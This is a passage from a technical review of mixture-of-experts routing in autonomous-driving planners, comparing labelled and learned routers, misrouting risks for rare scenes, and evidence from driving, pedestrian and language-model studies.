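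The recorded future is available only in training. In use, the routers receive the camera image, the car's state and the desired driving style (normal, aggressive or conservative), and they select one steering expert and one speed expert per plan. Eight experts give 15 combinations, so the planner can brake during a sharp right turn without a separate class for that manoeuvre. This partly solves the problem of the fixed list. The targets describe what the car did but not why. Slowing down for a red light and for a child can yield the same target, so the braking expert has to learn both. People no longer label scenes, but they still choose the four measurements and the number of groups.

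The ablations on NAVSIM show how much the targets matter:

| Experts | Steering and speed separate | Router targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 88.2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 86.9 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 87.0 |
| No | Yes | – | 87.8 |
| No | No | – | 87.6 |

With an unsupervised router, the mixture drives worse than the same design without experts, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the router being unstable. Supervising the router with the targets raises the score by 1.3 points, which puts the full model only 0.4 points above the version without experts. The paper reports no repeated runs, so this lead could be due to chance.

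ARTEMIS seemed to gain ten times as much from its experts on the same benchmark, without any targets. But without experts, ARTEMIS scored only 82.9, almost five points below the other model without experts. Perhaps an unsupervised mixture helps a weak planner and hinders a strong one, though two models are too few to say.

The targets do produce different experts. When Feng and colleagues switched off D3-MoE's routers and used the same pair of experts for every scene, the best of the 15 pairs scored 76.09 and the worst 22.19. In ARTEMIS, every expert scored above 81 on its own. D3-MoE's experts are more clearly specialised, so it depends far more on its routers than ARTEMIS does.

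### Experts for other road users, the road and the route

*PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the planner's information among experts, instead of dividing up the driving situations. The interaction expert receives features of the other road users, the geometry expert receives features of the map, and the intent expert receives the navigation command and the car's status. Each expert is a complete planner. A lorry lying across two lanes may not fit any skill on an engineer's list, but there is still an object, a road and a route to follow.

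Under this division, an expert with only the map can't brake for a pedestrian, so PrismAD combines the experts' outputs and keeps the interaction expert active for every input. The router receives the car's own features, the command, the detected objects and the map. For each plan, it outputs two sets of three weights, one for predicting how other road users will move and one for the car's own path.

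The three experts first train separately for 24 passes through the data, each with its own loss. They are then frozen while the router trains for five passes on the error of the combined output. Expert collapse can't leave an expert untrained, because all three finish learning before the router starts. But this also means the experts can't adapt to each other or to the router's mistakes.

PrismAD's ablations come from open-loop tests on nuScenes:

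| How the outputs combine | Distance from recorded path | Plans with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.62 m | 0.12% |
| Interaction expert alone | 0.552 m | 0.064% |
| Learned weights, all three experts | 0.55 m | 0.04% |
| Learned weights, top two | 0.55 m | 0.05% |
| Learned weights, top one | 0.74 m | 0.17% |

Ding and colleagues conclude from the poor result with equal weights that adaptive routing is essential. But equal weighting gives two thirds of the weight to experts that have no features of other road users, and the interaction expert alone does better than the equal mix. A fairer control would use constant weights that favour the interaction expert, as the learned weights do in the paper's example scenes. Without this control, we can't tell whether the router needs to adapt to the scene or only needs to learn which expert is generally best.

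The reported top-one error of 0.74 metres is odd because, if the interaction expert is always active, running one expert should mean running that one, with an error of 0.552 metres. The higher error makes sense if the router sometimes selected a different expert, in which case following its first choice was less accurate than always running the interaction expert.

The closed-loop results look better. NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves, recreates imminent collisions from nuScenes scenes. PrismAD crashed in 44.1% of runs, compared with 51.9% for DiffusionDrive, the planner it extends. Collisions with stationary obstacles fell from 32.4% to 21.8%, and side collisions from 51.6% to 35.2%, but frontal collisions rose from 71.6% to 75.2%. EMoE-Planner also failed against an oncoming vehicle, and an expert dedicated to interaction doesn't seem to have solved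 this problem.

### Learning from lost driving reward

The expert closest to the recorded path doesn't always drive best, because a ten-centimetre deviation can be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash beside a cyclist. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its router on the driving reward that a wrong choice would lose. The router selects one of three pathways through the model. The direct pathway goes straight from sensor features to a trajectory and takes 39 milliseconds. The reasoning pathway adds a vision-language expert and takes 158 milliseconds. The predictive pathway also has an expert that forecasts the surrounding traffic, and it takes 176.

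The router receives a bird's-eye view of the scene and 25 numbers describing the context, such as the car's speed, the angle of the next turn and the gap to the object ahead. Thirteen of the numbers indicate the type of situation, such as merging or following. People defined these types, but the router can learn to ignore them during training. The router chooses every 0.2 seconds and keeps each choice until the next.

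For each recorded moment on the training routes, Huang and colleagues generate plans from all three pathways and replay each plan for three seconds. Pathway $k$ earns the reward

$$r_k=\bar S_k-\lambda_d\min(\bar d_k,3)-\lambda_c\,\ell_k.$$

Here $\bar S_k$ is the change in the benchmark's driving score, $\bar d_k$ is the distance in metres from a reference driver's path, and $\ell_k$ is the computing time in seconds. Bars denote averages over four random seeds. In training, $\lambda_d = 2$ and $\lambda_c = 1.5$.

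The router first leaves the direct pathway with probability $g$. If it does, it takes the reasoning pathway with probability $h$ and the predictive one otherwise. The value of staying is $v^A=r_{\text{direct}}$, and the value of leaving is

$$v^D=h\,r_{\text{reasoning}}+(1-h)\,r_{\text{predictive}}.$$

With $v^*$ for the larger of the two, the first decision minimises

$$L_{\text{gate}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-g)(v^*-v^A)+g\,(v^*-v^D)\big].$$

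One of the two terms is always zero, because the better option has the value $v^*$. The other is the regret of the worse option multiplied by the probability of taking it. The second decision is trained to predict which of the two slower pathways earned more reward. Each example counts in proportion to the difference in reward, and only if leaving the direct pathway was worthwhile.

An example with two pathways, direct and predictive, shows how this differs from a label. The score changes and distances are made up, but the computing times and factors come from AgentMoT.

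| Scene and pathway | Score change | Distance | Time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, direct | 4.0 | 0.30 m | 0.04 s | 3.34 |
| Open road, predictive | 4.0 | 0.20 m | 0.18 s | 3.33 |
| Vehicle merging, direct | −30.0 | 1.00 m | 0.04 s | −32.06 |
| Vehicle merging, predictive | 4.0 | 0.40 m | 0.18 s | 2.93 |

On the open road the predictive plan is slightly more accurate, but its extra computing time outweighs this, and the direct pathway wins by 0.01. In the merging scene the direct plan hits the other vehicle and loses by 34.99. If the router favors neither pathway in either scene ($g=0.5$), its loss is 0.005 on the open road and about 17.5 at the merge. If it learned from labels that named the better pathway, the loss would be $-\log 0.5=0.69$ in both scenes, and training would give the near-tie as much weight as the crash.

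The reward-based loss may be slow to correct a router that is confidently wrong about a dangerous scene. The size of its gradient with respect to the router's score is the difference in reward multiplied by $g(1-g)$. In the merge example, that is about 8.7 for an undecided router but only 0.35 for one that is already 99% sure of the direct pathway. With a label, the gradient grows from 0.5 to 0.99 instead. Huang and colleagues also clip the most extreme one per cent of rewards at either end, so the worst errors count for less than they would in this example.

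Rewards of this kind also take a lot of computation. The final router learned from 139,737 recorded moments, and running three pathways with four seeds each on every moment produces almost 1.7 million plans. This is manageable for three pathways but infeasible for all the possible routes through StateTransformer-2. The replay ends after three seconds and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so the reward doesn't reflect mistakes that cause trouble later or that another driver would have reacted to.

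Huang and colleagues compared the router with each pathway on its own, on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive:

| Pathway | Driving score | Success rate | Share of the router's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 86.37 | 69.55% | 55% |
| Always reasoning | 86.68 | 68.18% | 11% |
| Always predictive | 87.91 | 69.55% | 35% |
| Learned router | 89.70 | 73.64% | |

The router completes nine more routes than the best fixed pathway and cuts the average planning time from 176 to 99 milliseconds. There is no test with random choices, but weighting the three fixed scores by how often the router uses each pathway gives a rough estimate of 86.9, almost three points below the router's actual score. This suggests that the score depends on when the router uses each pathway, not just how often, and it is better evidence for learned routing than any of the other designs offers. It isn't conclusive, since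 random switching in the middle of a manoeuvre might cause problems of its own.

A second test, on 41 validation routes, was less favourable to the router. Its plans averaged 0.11 points more reward than the predictive pathway's (95% interval −0.02 to 0.23). With a heavier penalty on computing time, the advantage was 0.14 points (0.01 to 0.27). The router's clearest benefit over always using the slowest pathway is that it saves time.

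The router also can't help when every pathway fails. Each of the three completes four of the ten routes that require giving way, and so does the router. For such cases, Huang and colleagues added a library of separate driving tools, including one for yielding to emergency vehicles. With these tools the system completes nine of the ten routes, but engineers had to think of the tools in advance, as with skill labels.

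### Labelled and learned divisions compared

Labels have had mixed effects in driving models. ARTEMIS lost 3.5 points when navigation commands selected its experts, while D3-MoE gained 1.3 points from targets based on recorded motion. Label quality probably explains the difference, because the navigation commands were coarse and sometimes wrong.

A more direct comparison comes from a simulated walking robot. In *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors*, Ly, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid five experts, for rough ground, stairs up, stairs down, gaps and hurdles. A router trained with terrain labels identified the terrain correctly 97.1% of the time. Four routers trained without labels gave all experts nearly equal weight, so the experts did not divide the work. With labels, the experts did become different. Replacing the router's choice with a random expert at every step reduced the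 robot's reward by 61.1%, though part of that drop must come from changing experts about 40 times a second. Yet on the terrain used for training, a single expert did as well as the five trained with labels.

A clear division is still useful because engineers can trace bad driving to a particular expert. With ARTEMIS or StateTransformer-2, they would first have to work out what each expert does, and Lasy and colleagues' findings on language models suggest there may be no simple answer.

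Learned divisions are more flexible, but the differences between scenes that they capture depend on the loss, and an imitation loss gives little weight to risk. Suppose that separate experts for fast and slow roads would reduce the error by 5 centimetres in 90% of recordings, while separate experts for streets with and without hidden pedestrians would reduce it by 2 metres in one recording out of a thousand. The first division lowers the average error by 4.5 centimetres and the second by 0.2, so training favours the division by speed. The router may then send a harmless street and a dangerous one to the same expert because the traffic on both moves at 30 km/h.

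A reward like AgentMoT's can reverse this order. If one moment in a thousand involves a possible loss of 35 points and every other moment a loss of 0.01, the rare moments contribute more than three times as much to the average loss as all the others combined. The reward can do this only for dangers that occur in the training data and that the driving score penalises. A learned router has no more guidance than a labelled one for dangers absent from the data.

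## The case that the router is a point of failure

A router is trained on the same recordings as the experts it selects. Most of those recordings show lane following, where almost any expert drives acceptably and a wrong choice does little harm. Few show emergencies, where the choice may decide whether the car stops in time, so the router has the fewest examples of the scenes where its choice matters most. A dense model has the same shortage of examples, but only a mixture can contain an expert that would have braked and fail to select it.

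### Why rare skills lose out in training

Suppose one scene in a thousand calls for the braking expert, and the camera picks up a head moving behind a parked van. Suppose also that this sight is 100 times likelier in braking scenes than in others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the scene calls for braking is

$$\frac{0.001\times 100}{0.001\times 100+0.999\times 1}\approx 0.09.$$

A router that gives the braking expert a probability of 9% is not making an error, since ten out of eleven such scenes don't need that expert. The evidence would have to be about 1,000 times more likely in braking scenes than in others to bring the probability to one half. But selecting the most probable expert treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed emergency is more than ten times as bad as needless caution, the braking expert is the better choice even at 9%. A driving reward like AgentMoT's can train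 the router to make this choice, but a label loss like DriveMoE's cannot, because it is lowest when the router's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. Running the top three experts also helps a little, although an expert with a probability of 9% still has a small weight in the plan.

Real frequencies may be even lower. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University reports that less than 0.01% of nuPlan training samples contain jaywalking pedestrians or unguarded obstacles, but it doesn't explain how it counted them. At 0.01%, the router would give the braking expert only 1% on the same evidence.

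Top-k routing adds a problem of its own, because training evaluates only the experts that ran. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write out the gradient for a router that renormalises the weights of its selected experts. If $C$ is the loss, $s_j$ the score of expert $j$, $g_j$ its weight and $h$ the combined output, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j}=\begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h C\cdot\big(E_j(x)-h\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

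The gradient shows whether more output from an expert that ran would have lowered the loss, but it is zero for an idle expert, so training provides no signal that the idle expert would have done better on this input. Load balancing can bring that expert back into use, but the load-balancing gradient depends only on how heavily the experts are used and the probabilities the router assigns them.

To see what this does to a trained model, Yoon and colleagues had language models solve mathematics problems and kept the correct solutions. For each token, they compared the experts the router had selected with 32 other selections of the same size. They grouped the tokens by the average probability that the alternatives gave to the token in the solution. These are the results for the last layer of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B:

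| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's selection was the best of 33 | Probability with the router's selection | Probability with the best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The router chooses well on easy tokens, where the choice hardly matters. On hard tokens the choice matters a lot, and the router's selection is the best of 33 only 0.8% of the time, against about 3% for a random pick. That figure makes the router look worse than it is, because its selection ranks in the top ten for 36.7% of hard tokens, against 30.3% by chance, which makes it roughly average. The best selection is also identified only in hindsight, and Yoon and colleagues concede that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the token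 in the solution was itself sampled by luck.

When only the last layer's router was retrained, the model solved slightly more competition problems. This suggests that some of the loss on hard tokens comes from routing. But on the original solutions, the model gave hard tokens a slightly lower probability with the retrained router than before (35.0% against 37.5%), so it is not clear why it improved. ARTEMIS and StateTransformer-2 also train their routers by imitation and run only the selected experts. They probably have the same gap in their training signal, but this experiment used text, not driving data.

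Load balancing keeps experts from falling idle, but it can also fill a specialized expert's training with unrelated scenes. If six experts share a million scenes equally, each receives about 166,700. Suppose braking scenes are 0.1% of the data and the router sends all 1,000 of them to the same expert. They make up only 0.6% of that expert's training, and the other 99.4% comes from other classes, mostly lane following. The braking expert is then subject to the same interference that separate experts were supposed to prevent.

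*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that balancing also leads to systematic misrouting where two domains meet. Balancing encourages each expert to specialize in a region of the training data, and the router sends new inputs to the expert whose region they resemble. A text full of technical vocabulary may go to a computer science expert even if the question is about something else, and that expert then answers confidently. The driving equivalent might be a residential street that resembles ordinary lane following until a ball rolls into the road. The argument is conceptual, and its examples come from language models.

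### What goes wrong on the road

A router that receives only the front image, like DriveMoE's camera router, can't respond to an ambulance behind the car. More training doesn't help, because the router can at best learn the choice that works on average with and without the ambulance. If the ambulance is there once in a thousand times, that will be the choice suited to its absence. A dense model that processes all cameras at least receives the evidence. Giving the router every camera would remove the problem, but also much of the saving in computation that made selecting a camera attractive.

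Another weakness of top-k routing is that when two scores are nearly equal, a small change in either can abruptly change which experts are selected. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) add random noise to the scores during training and prove that this makes the selection change gradually. With $M$ experts, the probability of selecting any one of them changes by at most $M^2$ times the largest change in a score. The noise is removed after training, so the selection can still change abruptly when the model is in use.

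Suppose the braking expert's score leads the lane-following expert's by 0.05 on average, and image noise shifts this lead from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is normally distributed, the lane-following expert scores higher in about 16% of frames. If the model plans ten times a second and the noise is independent between frames, the selected expert changes about 2.7 times a second, and the target speed may jump each time. Noise in successive camera frames is usually related, so the real rate would probably be lower. Switching also matters only if the two experts disagree.

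*A Knowledge-Driven Diffusion Policy for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Based on Expert Routing* (2025) shows that experts switch during a manoeuvre. At a roundabout, one expert activates in short bursts as the car enters and leaves. This looks like sensible specialisation, and it is unclear from the activations alone whether the plan jumps, but the switches come just when the car must steer precisely. Even *DeltaForge*, which selects experts only once per clip, can switch abruptly from one clip to the next.

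A wrong choice can also make the next one harder, because it takes the car off course. Suppose the router chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ after a good choice and with a higher probability $q$ after a bad one. In the long run, the share of wrong choices is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-q+\varepsilon},$$

and wrong choices come in runs with an average length of $1/(1-q)$. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the results are:

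| Error rate after a bad choice ($q$) | Share of wrong choices | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no feedback) | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 10 |

Moderate feedback does little harm, but strong feedback multiplies the errors by nine. If the router chooses five times a second, as in AgentMoT, ten wrong choices in a row last two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. An open-loop test has no such feedback, so it would give an error rate of 1% in all three cases.

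### Clusters, and inputs that belong to none

Chen and colleagues make the best theoretical argument in the router's favour. They prove that a router can learn by itself how to divide a problem. In their artificial data, every input belongs to one of several clusters and consists of several patches. One patch identifies the cluster. Another contains the answer, encoded differently in each cluster, and a third contains a misleading answer in another cluster's code. The rest are noise. If the misleading patch is as strong as the correct one, any single network that processes the patches separately and adds up the results is wrong at least 12.5% of the time, while a mixture with nonlinear experts has an error close to zero.

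At the start of training, the router spreads the inputs almost evenly, and random differences between the experts make each one better at one cluster. The router then learns the patches that identify each cluster and sends the cluster to an expert that can handle it. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) derives a similar sequence, in which the experts start over once the router has learned the clusters. In an experiment with four clusters and eight experts, Chen and colleagues' mixture reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a single network with the same number of filters. In one run with perfect accuracy, four of the experts handled one cluster each and the other four received no inputs.

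The proof assumes that all clusters are equally common, that their signals don't overlap, and that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Rare skills violate the first assumption, and new cities violate the last. The data must also contain clusters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the mixture did no better than a single network (95.3% against 95.5%). When the task was to detect whether a photograph had been rotated, where the kinds of object plausibly form clusters, the mixture scored 92.6% and the single network 88.2%.

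The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside every cluster, but the form of the router suggests what happens to them. Each score measures how far the input points in a direction that training has associated with an expert. If a new kind of scene matches none of these directions, the scores are nearly equal and noise determines which expert is selected. More often, the scene will partly match one. A country road blocked by a landslide has the same verges, sky and lane markings as a clear one, so the router will probably select the lane-following expert, perhaps with high confidence. It has no way to assign probability to "none of these". Resemblance is a reasonable guide in general, but the router has learned which features separate its training clusters, and those features may not include rocks on the road.

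### Mixtures under feature noise

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares a mixture with a dense model that has the same total number of parameters. In its theory, the features fall into blocks, one for each expert. Each input uses a single block, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the features in that block. Random noise affects all the blocks in both training and use. Both models are linear and have the best possible coefficients, as if learned from unlimited data.

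With one feature per block, the formulas become quite simple. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that belong to expert $i$, $\beta_i$ the true coefficient, $\lambda^2$ the variance of the feature and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The average squared errors are

$$R_{\text{mixture}}=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2\beta_i^2}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2},\qquad R_{\text{dense}}=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2\beta_i^2}{p_i\lambda^2+\sigma^2}.$$

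Because $p_i$ is at most one, the dense model's denominator is no larger than the experts', so its error is at least as large. This is because the dense model takes in noise from every block although only one contains a signal, and it has to shrink its coefficients to limit the effect of that noise. With six equally common blocks, $\lambda^2=6$, $\sigma^2=1$ and true coefficients of 1, the dense model's coefficients are 0.5 and its error is 3.0. Each expert's coefficient is 0.86, and the error with experts is also 0.86.

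All this assumes correct routing. Now suppose a bus ahead has a life-size cyclist painted on its back. The picture activates the block of the yielding expert at twice the usual strength, although the scene belongs to the lane-following expert. The same example gives these errors:

| Input | Mixture | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.86 | 3.0 |
| Painted cyclist, correct expert | 0.86 | 9.0 |
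| Painted cyclist, wrong expert | 24.4 | 9.0 |

In this example, the mixture's output depends only on the road if the router selects the right expert and only on the painted cyclist if it selects the wrong one, while the dense model's output depends partly on both. On inputs with a painted cyclist, the mixture is better as long as the router misroutes fewer than about 35% of them. Averaged over all driving, it is worse only if such misrouted inputs make up more than about 12% of the total. In theory, the mixture therefore does better on average, but its worst errors, the ones that cause accidents, are much larger. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz give general expressions for the misrouted case but prove no inequality, saying only that a dense model might perform better in some situations.

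A nearly perfect router has been proved possible, but under conditions that driving data don't meet. The proof assumes that the router learns from correct labels and that all classes have about the same number of examples. It also requires a minimum number of examples in each class. If that minimum is 1,000, six equally common classes reach it with 6,000 examples in total, but a class that makes up 0.1% of the data needs a dataset of a million.

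Another of their results is weaker for rare skills. They write that when noise is stronger in deployment than in training and the routing stays correct, the mixture keeps its advantage if the signal's variance is more than four times the noise's. In the one-feature case, extra noise adds less error to the mixture than to the dense model only if this ratio exceeds $1/\sqrt{p_i}$, which is about 2.4 for six equally common skills but about 32 for a skill with a share of 0.1%. Noise affects the dense model less here only because its coefficient for such a rare skill is almost zero, so it barely responds to the skill.

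Their experiments mostly favour mixtures. On photographs with heavy artificial noise, a mixture called V-MoE classified 59.7% correctly and a dense model 46.6%, although the two were almost level on clean images. The router also worked from the noisy images, so noise evidently doesn't have to ruin the routing. However, the mixture received higher-resolution images (384 pixels across instead of 224), which may explain part of the difference.

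### Evidence from driving and pedestrian data

*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) measures misrouting in a driving planner that has a shared component and four experts, each trained for one area. One of the routers tested is a small network that receives features such as the number of lanes, their curvature and the speed of nearby vehicles. It distinguished the four training areas without error. But in three unfamiliar areas in Aichi Prefecture, Japan, it sent most scenes to the expert for a university campus in Tokyo, and the planned paths strayed sideways by 25.6 metres on average. Using the Nagoya expert for every scene reduced the average to 13.7 metres.

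A perfect choice for each scene would have improved on the Nagoya expert by only 0.9 metres, while the router did almost twelve metres worse than that expert. Another router, which learned directly from the sideways offsets, avoided misrouting by selecting the Nagoya expert almost every time.

This comparison has several limits. It covers 24 scenes, and nearly all of the increase in offset came from an open park, where it rose from 31.9 to 63.3 metres. In one of the other areas, the router did exactly as well as the fixed expert. The offset is the largest sideways distance from the line of the starting lane, so correct turns count towards it too. The test is also open-loop, and another experiment by Li and colleagues, which did not involve routing, shows that open-loop gains may not carry over to closed-loop driving. After they fine-tuned the planner on other cities, its offset in Singapore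 fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, but its closed-loop score dropped from 0.858 to 0.598.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the scene contains enough information to choose the best expert. They trained classifiers to predict it from scene features or from the planner's internal representation. Even with 104 scenes, the classifiers did no better than always picking the expert that was most often best. *GEMINUS* (2025) is a camera-based driving model with five scenario experts and a global one. Its router is most accurate for overtaking and traffic signs, where an obstacle or a sign is plainly visible, and less accurate in the other three kinds of scenario. Both results fit the view that routers fail when the evidence for a choice is weak or missing.

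The other mechanisms have less direct support in driving. The bursts at the roundabout show that experts switched, but not that the plan jumped. Codevilla and colleagues' tests of steering errors used no learned router, so they give no value for $q$. Feng and colleagues report no comparison of ARTEMIS with and without load balancing. The claim that routers do worse on a skill because it is rare is still an inference from the arithmetic and from language models.

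The closest test of routing on rare cases is in *AMEND* (Mercurius, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024), which predicts where pedestrians filmed from above will walk next. It groups the training scenes into three clusters and trains an expert for each. Every expert learns from all the scenes but gives more weight to its own cluster. *AMEND* then runs all three experts on the training data and trains the router to predict which expert's prediction came closest to the actual path, so the router's training does compare the alternatives.

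The hardest 1% of scenes are those where a simple motion filter makes the largest errors. On these scenes, the error in the predicted final position fell from 0.89 without experts to 0.75 with them. Over all scenes it barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AMD*, object to defining rare cases by one model's error alone, because this overlooks how varied they are.

Mercurius and colleagues report that their router selects the best of the three experts 39% of the time by average error along the path and 37% by error at the end. Choosing at random would give 33%, and always choosing the expert that is most often best might give more. They don't report the prediction error that a perfect router would achieve, so the routing regret is unknown.

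The hit rate is also a poor guide to that regret. A simpler rule, selecting the expert with the nearest cluster, finds the best expert almost as often as the router (36% against 38%), but its final-position error on the hardest scenes is 0.85, compared with the router's 0.75. The error there seems to depend mostly on a few choices. All three experts learned from the same scenes, so when the router misses, its chosen expert may often predict almost the same path as the best one.

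## The case that the exact choice of expert matters little

Choosing the wrong expert may often do no real harm, although the arguments for training a router and for distrusting it both assume that it does. Experts that learn from overlapping data acquire overlapping skills, so the second-best expert may drive almost as well as the best. In *DeltaForge*, for example, the experts for vehicle dynamics appear to be interchangeable. If this is common, many choices that count as wrong are harmless, and a router's accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Most of the evidence, however, comes from models that classify images or predict text.

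### The cost of a wrong choice

Let $L_i(x)$ be the loss when expert $i$ handles scene $x$. The routing regret of choosing that expert is its loss minus the loss of the best available one:

$$R_i(x)=L_i(x)-\min_j L_j(x).$$

It is zero for the best expert and for any expert that does equally well. If the router selects expert $i$ with probability $r_i(x)$, and scene $x$ occurs with probability $P(x)$, the expected cost of misrouting is

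$$\bar R=\sum_x P(x)\sum_i r_i(x)\,R_i(x).$$

With top-k routing, $i$ stands for a set of experts instead of a single one.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of $R_i(x)$. Suppose one router is wrong in 35% of scenes, about as often as DriveMoE's skill router disagrees with its labels (65.40% accuracy), and each mistake adds 0.02 metres to the planned path's error. Its expected added error is $0.35\times 0.02=0.007$ metres. A second router is wrong in only 1% of scenes, but each mistake adds 5 metres, so its expected added error is $0.01\times 5=0.05$ metres, about seven times as much.

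Yoon and colleagues compared 33 selections of experts for each token. Their results provide real numbers for this sum, measured in the probability of the correct token instead of metres. The table counts a selection as wrong if it was not the best of the 33.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Share of wrong selections | Average regret (percentage points) | Share of total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
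| Easy | 78.7% | 64% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Medium | 14.3% | 24% | 11.0 | 50% |
| Hard | 6.9% | 12% | 20.4 | 45% |

Almost two thirds of the wrong selections fall on easy tokens, but these errors cause only a twentieth of the regret. The hard tokens, which make up a fifth of all tokens, cause nearly all of it. In the three other language models Yoon and colleagues tested, the average regret was at most 0.4 points on easy tokens and between 11.8 and 24.9 points on hard ones.

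### A bound on router stability

Switching between two experts is harmless if both would have produced the same output. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, turn this into a bound on the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. They consider a mixture in which every expert runs. If $K_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of expert $i$, $w_i$ the row of the router's matrix that scores it, and $\bar w(x)$ the average of these rows weighted by the router's probabilities, the whole model's constant satisfies

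$$K\le\max_i K_i+\sup_x\Big\|\sum_i p_i(x)\,E_i(x)\,\big(w_i-\bar w(x)\big)\Big\|.$$

The first term is the sensitivity of the most sensitive expert, and the second is what the router can add. With two experts and a single output, the expression inside the second term simplifies to

$$p\,(1-p)\,|E_1-E_2|\,\|w_1-w_2\|.$$

With the target speeds from the earlier example and $\|w_1-w_2\|=1$, the term is $0.25\times 30=7.5$ km/h per unit of input change if the router gives equal weight to lane following at 30 km/h and emergency braking at 0 km/h. If it gives equal weight to lane following and yielding at 20 km/h, the term is only 2.5. If it puts 99% of the weight on lane following and 1% on braking, the term is 0.3. The router therefore adds much sensitivity only where it splits its weight between experts with very different outputs. Top-k routing doesn't obey the bound because its output can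 jump, but the jump is also small if the two experts' outputs are close.

Puigcerver and colleagues attacked V-MoE, an image classifier, to see whether trained experts agree where the router is undecided. Each mixture layer in V-MoE has 32 experts, two of which process each image patch. The attack changed every pixel slightly, in 40 steps, to make the classification as wrong as possible. V-MoE misclassified 17.8% of clean images, compared with 19.3% for a dense model with the same backbone, and it remained more accurate than the dense model over a wide range of attack strengths.

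The attacks also changed which experts ran. Puigcerver and colleagues took all the experts selected before or after an attack and measured the fraction that were not selected both times. In one early layer this fraction reached about 0.2, and about 0.5 with a stronger attack. Replacing one of a patch's two experts gives 0.67, so 0.5 could mean that three out of four patches had one expert replaced. Because accuracy held up better than the dense model's, Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts produce similar outputs near the boundary where the router switches between them.

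This is plausible but indirect. The attack targeted the final classification, and the experiment doesn't separate the damage caused by new routes from that caused by the altered pixels. Running the altered images through the originally selected experts would have separated the two. V-MoE also uses about 40% more computation per image than the dense model, which may account for some of its lead.

Another of their results supports redundancy more directly. When they fine-tuned models with different numbers of experts on ImageNet, all those with more than two experts were about equally accurate under attack. But on the much larger dataset used for the first stage of training, adding experts improved accuracy under attack, up to 16 experts. How much experts overlap seems to depend on how demanding the task is.

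### Routes that change with the input

In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models under a distribution shift that was not designed to cause errors. They trained models to tell positive from negative sentences, then rewrote the test sentences in ten ways, for example as tweets, as poetry or in the style of the Bible. Each mixture has a dense counterpart that uses a similar number of parameters per token. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns show averages over the ten rewritings.

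| Dense model and mixture | Original, dense | Original, mixture | Rewritten, dense | Rewritten, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base and Switch-base | 93.8 | 94.5 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| Pythia-410M and MoLM-350M | 92.4 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| OpenLlama-3B and LlamaMoE-3B | 96.8 | 96.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 |

The mixtures lose 0.4 to 0.8 points less than the dense models when the style changes. This advantage is small, but it shows that a router need not make a model more fragile.

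The routes changed a good deal. In MoLM-350M, the router sent about 26 tokens to different experts in the first layer, 1,058 in layer 8 and 18 in the last. Some difference is unavoidable because a rewritten sentence contains different words. Chen and colleagues think the changes help because the outer layers keep extracting the same meaning while the middle layers use other experts to handle the unusual style. If so, the choice of expert matters and the router chose well. But interchangeable experts in the middle layers would produce the same numbers. Selecting experts at random in those layers would show which explanation is right.

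Changing the route can also have little effect even when the experts are very different. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examines language models that combine the parameters of several others and often select different experts as a result. It measures similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The combined outputs of the old and new selections had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.98, although even the most similar pairs of swapped experts averaged only 0.04 to 0.10. Random swaps that kept the same number of experts, with the same weights, gave combined outputs whose cosine was 0.11 to 0.15 lower, so the retained experts do not explain all of the stability.

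They probably explain much of it. Suppose three experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their outputs are unrelated and equally large. Replacing the third expert with another unrelated one gives a cosine of

$$\frac{0.5^2+0.3^2}{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.89,$$

while replacing the first gives only 0.34. A mistake at the bottom of the router's ranking changes little, but a mistake at the top changes nearly everything. This gives DriveMoE, which runs several experts at once, more protection than EMoE-Planner.

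### Forced misrouting

The most direct test is to override the router, which *UniPool* (2026) does in three production language models by selecting experts at random in one layer at a time, in the deeper half of the network. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. This is the best evidence that a single bad choice does little harm, at least when the other layers still route normally.

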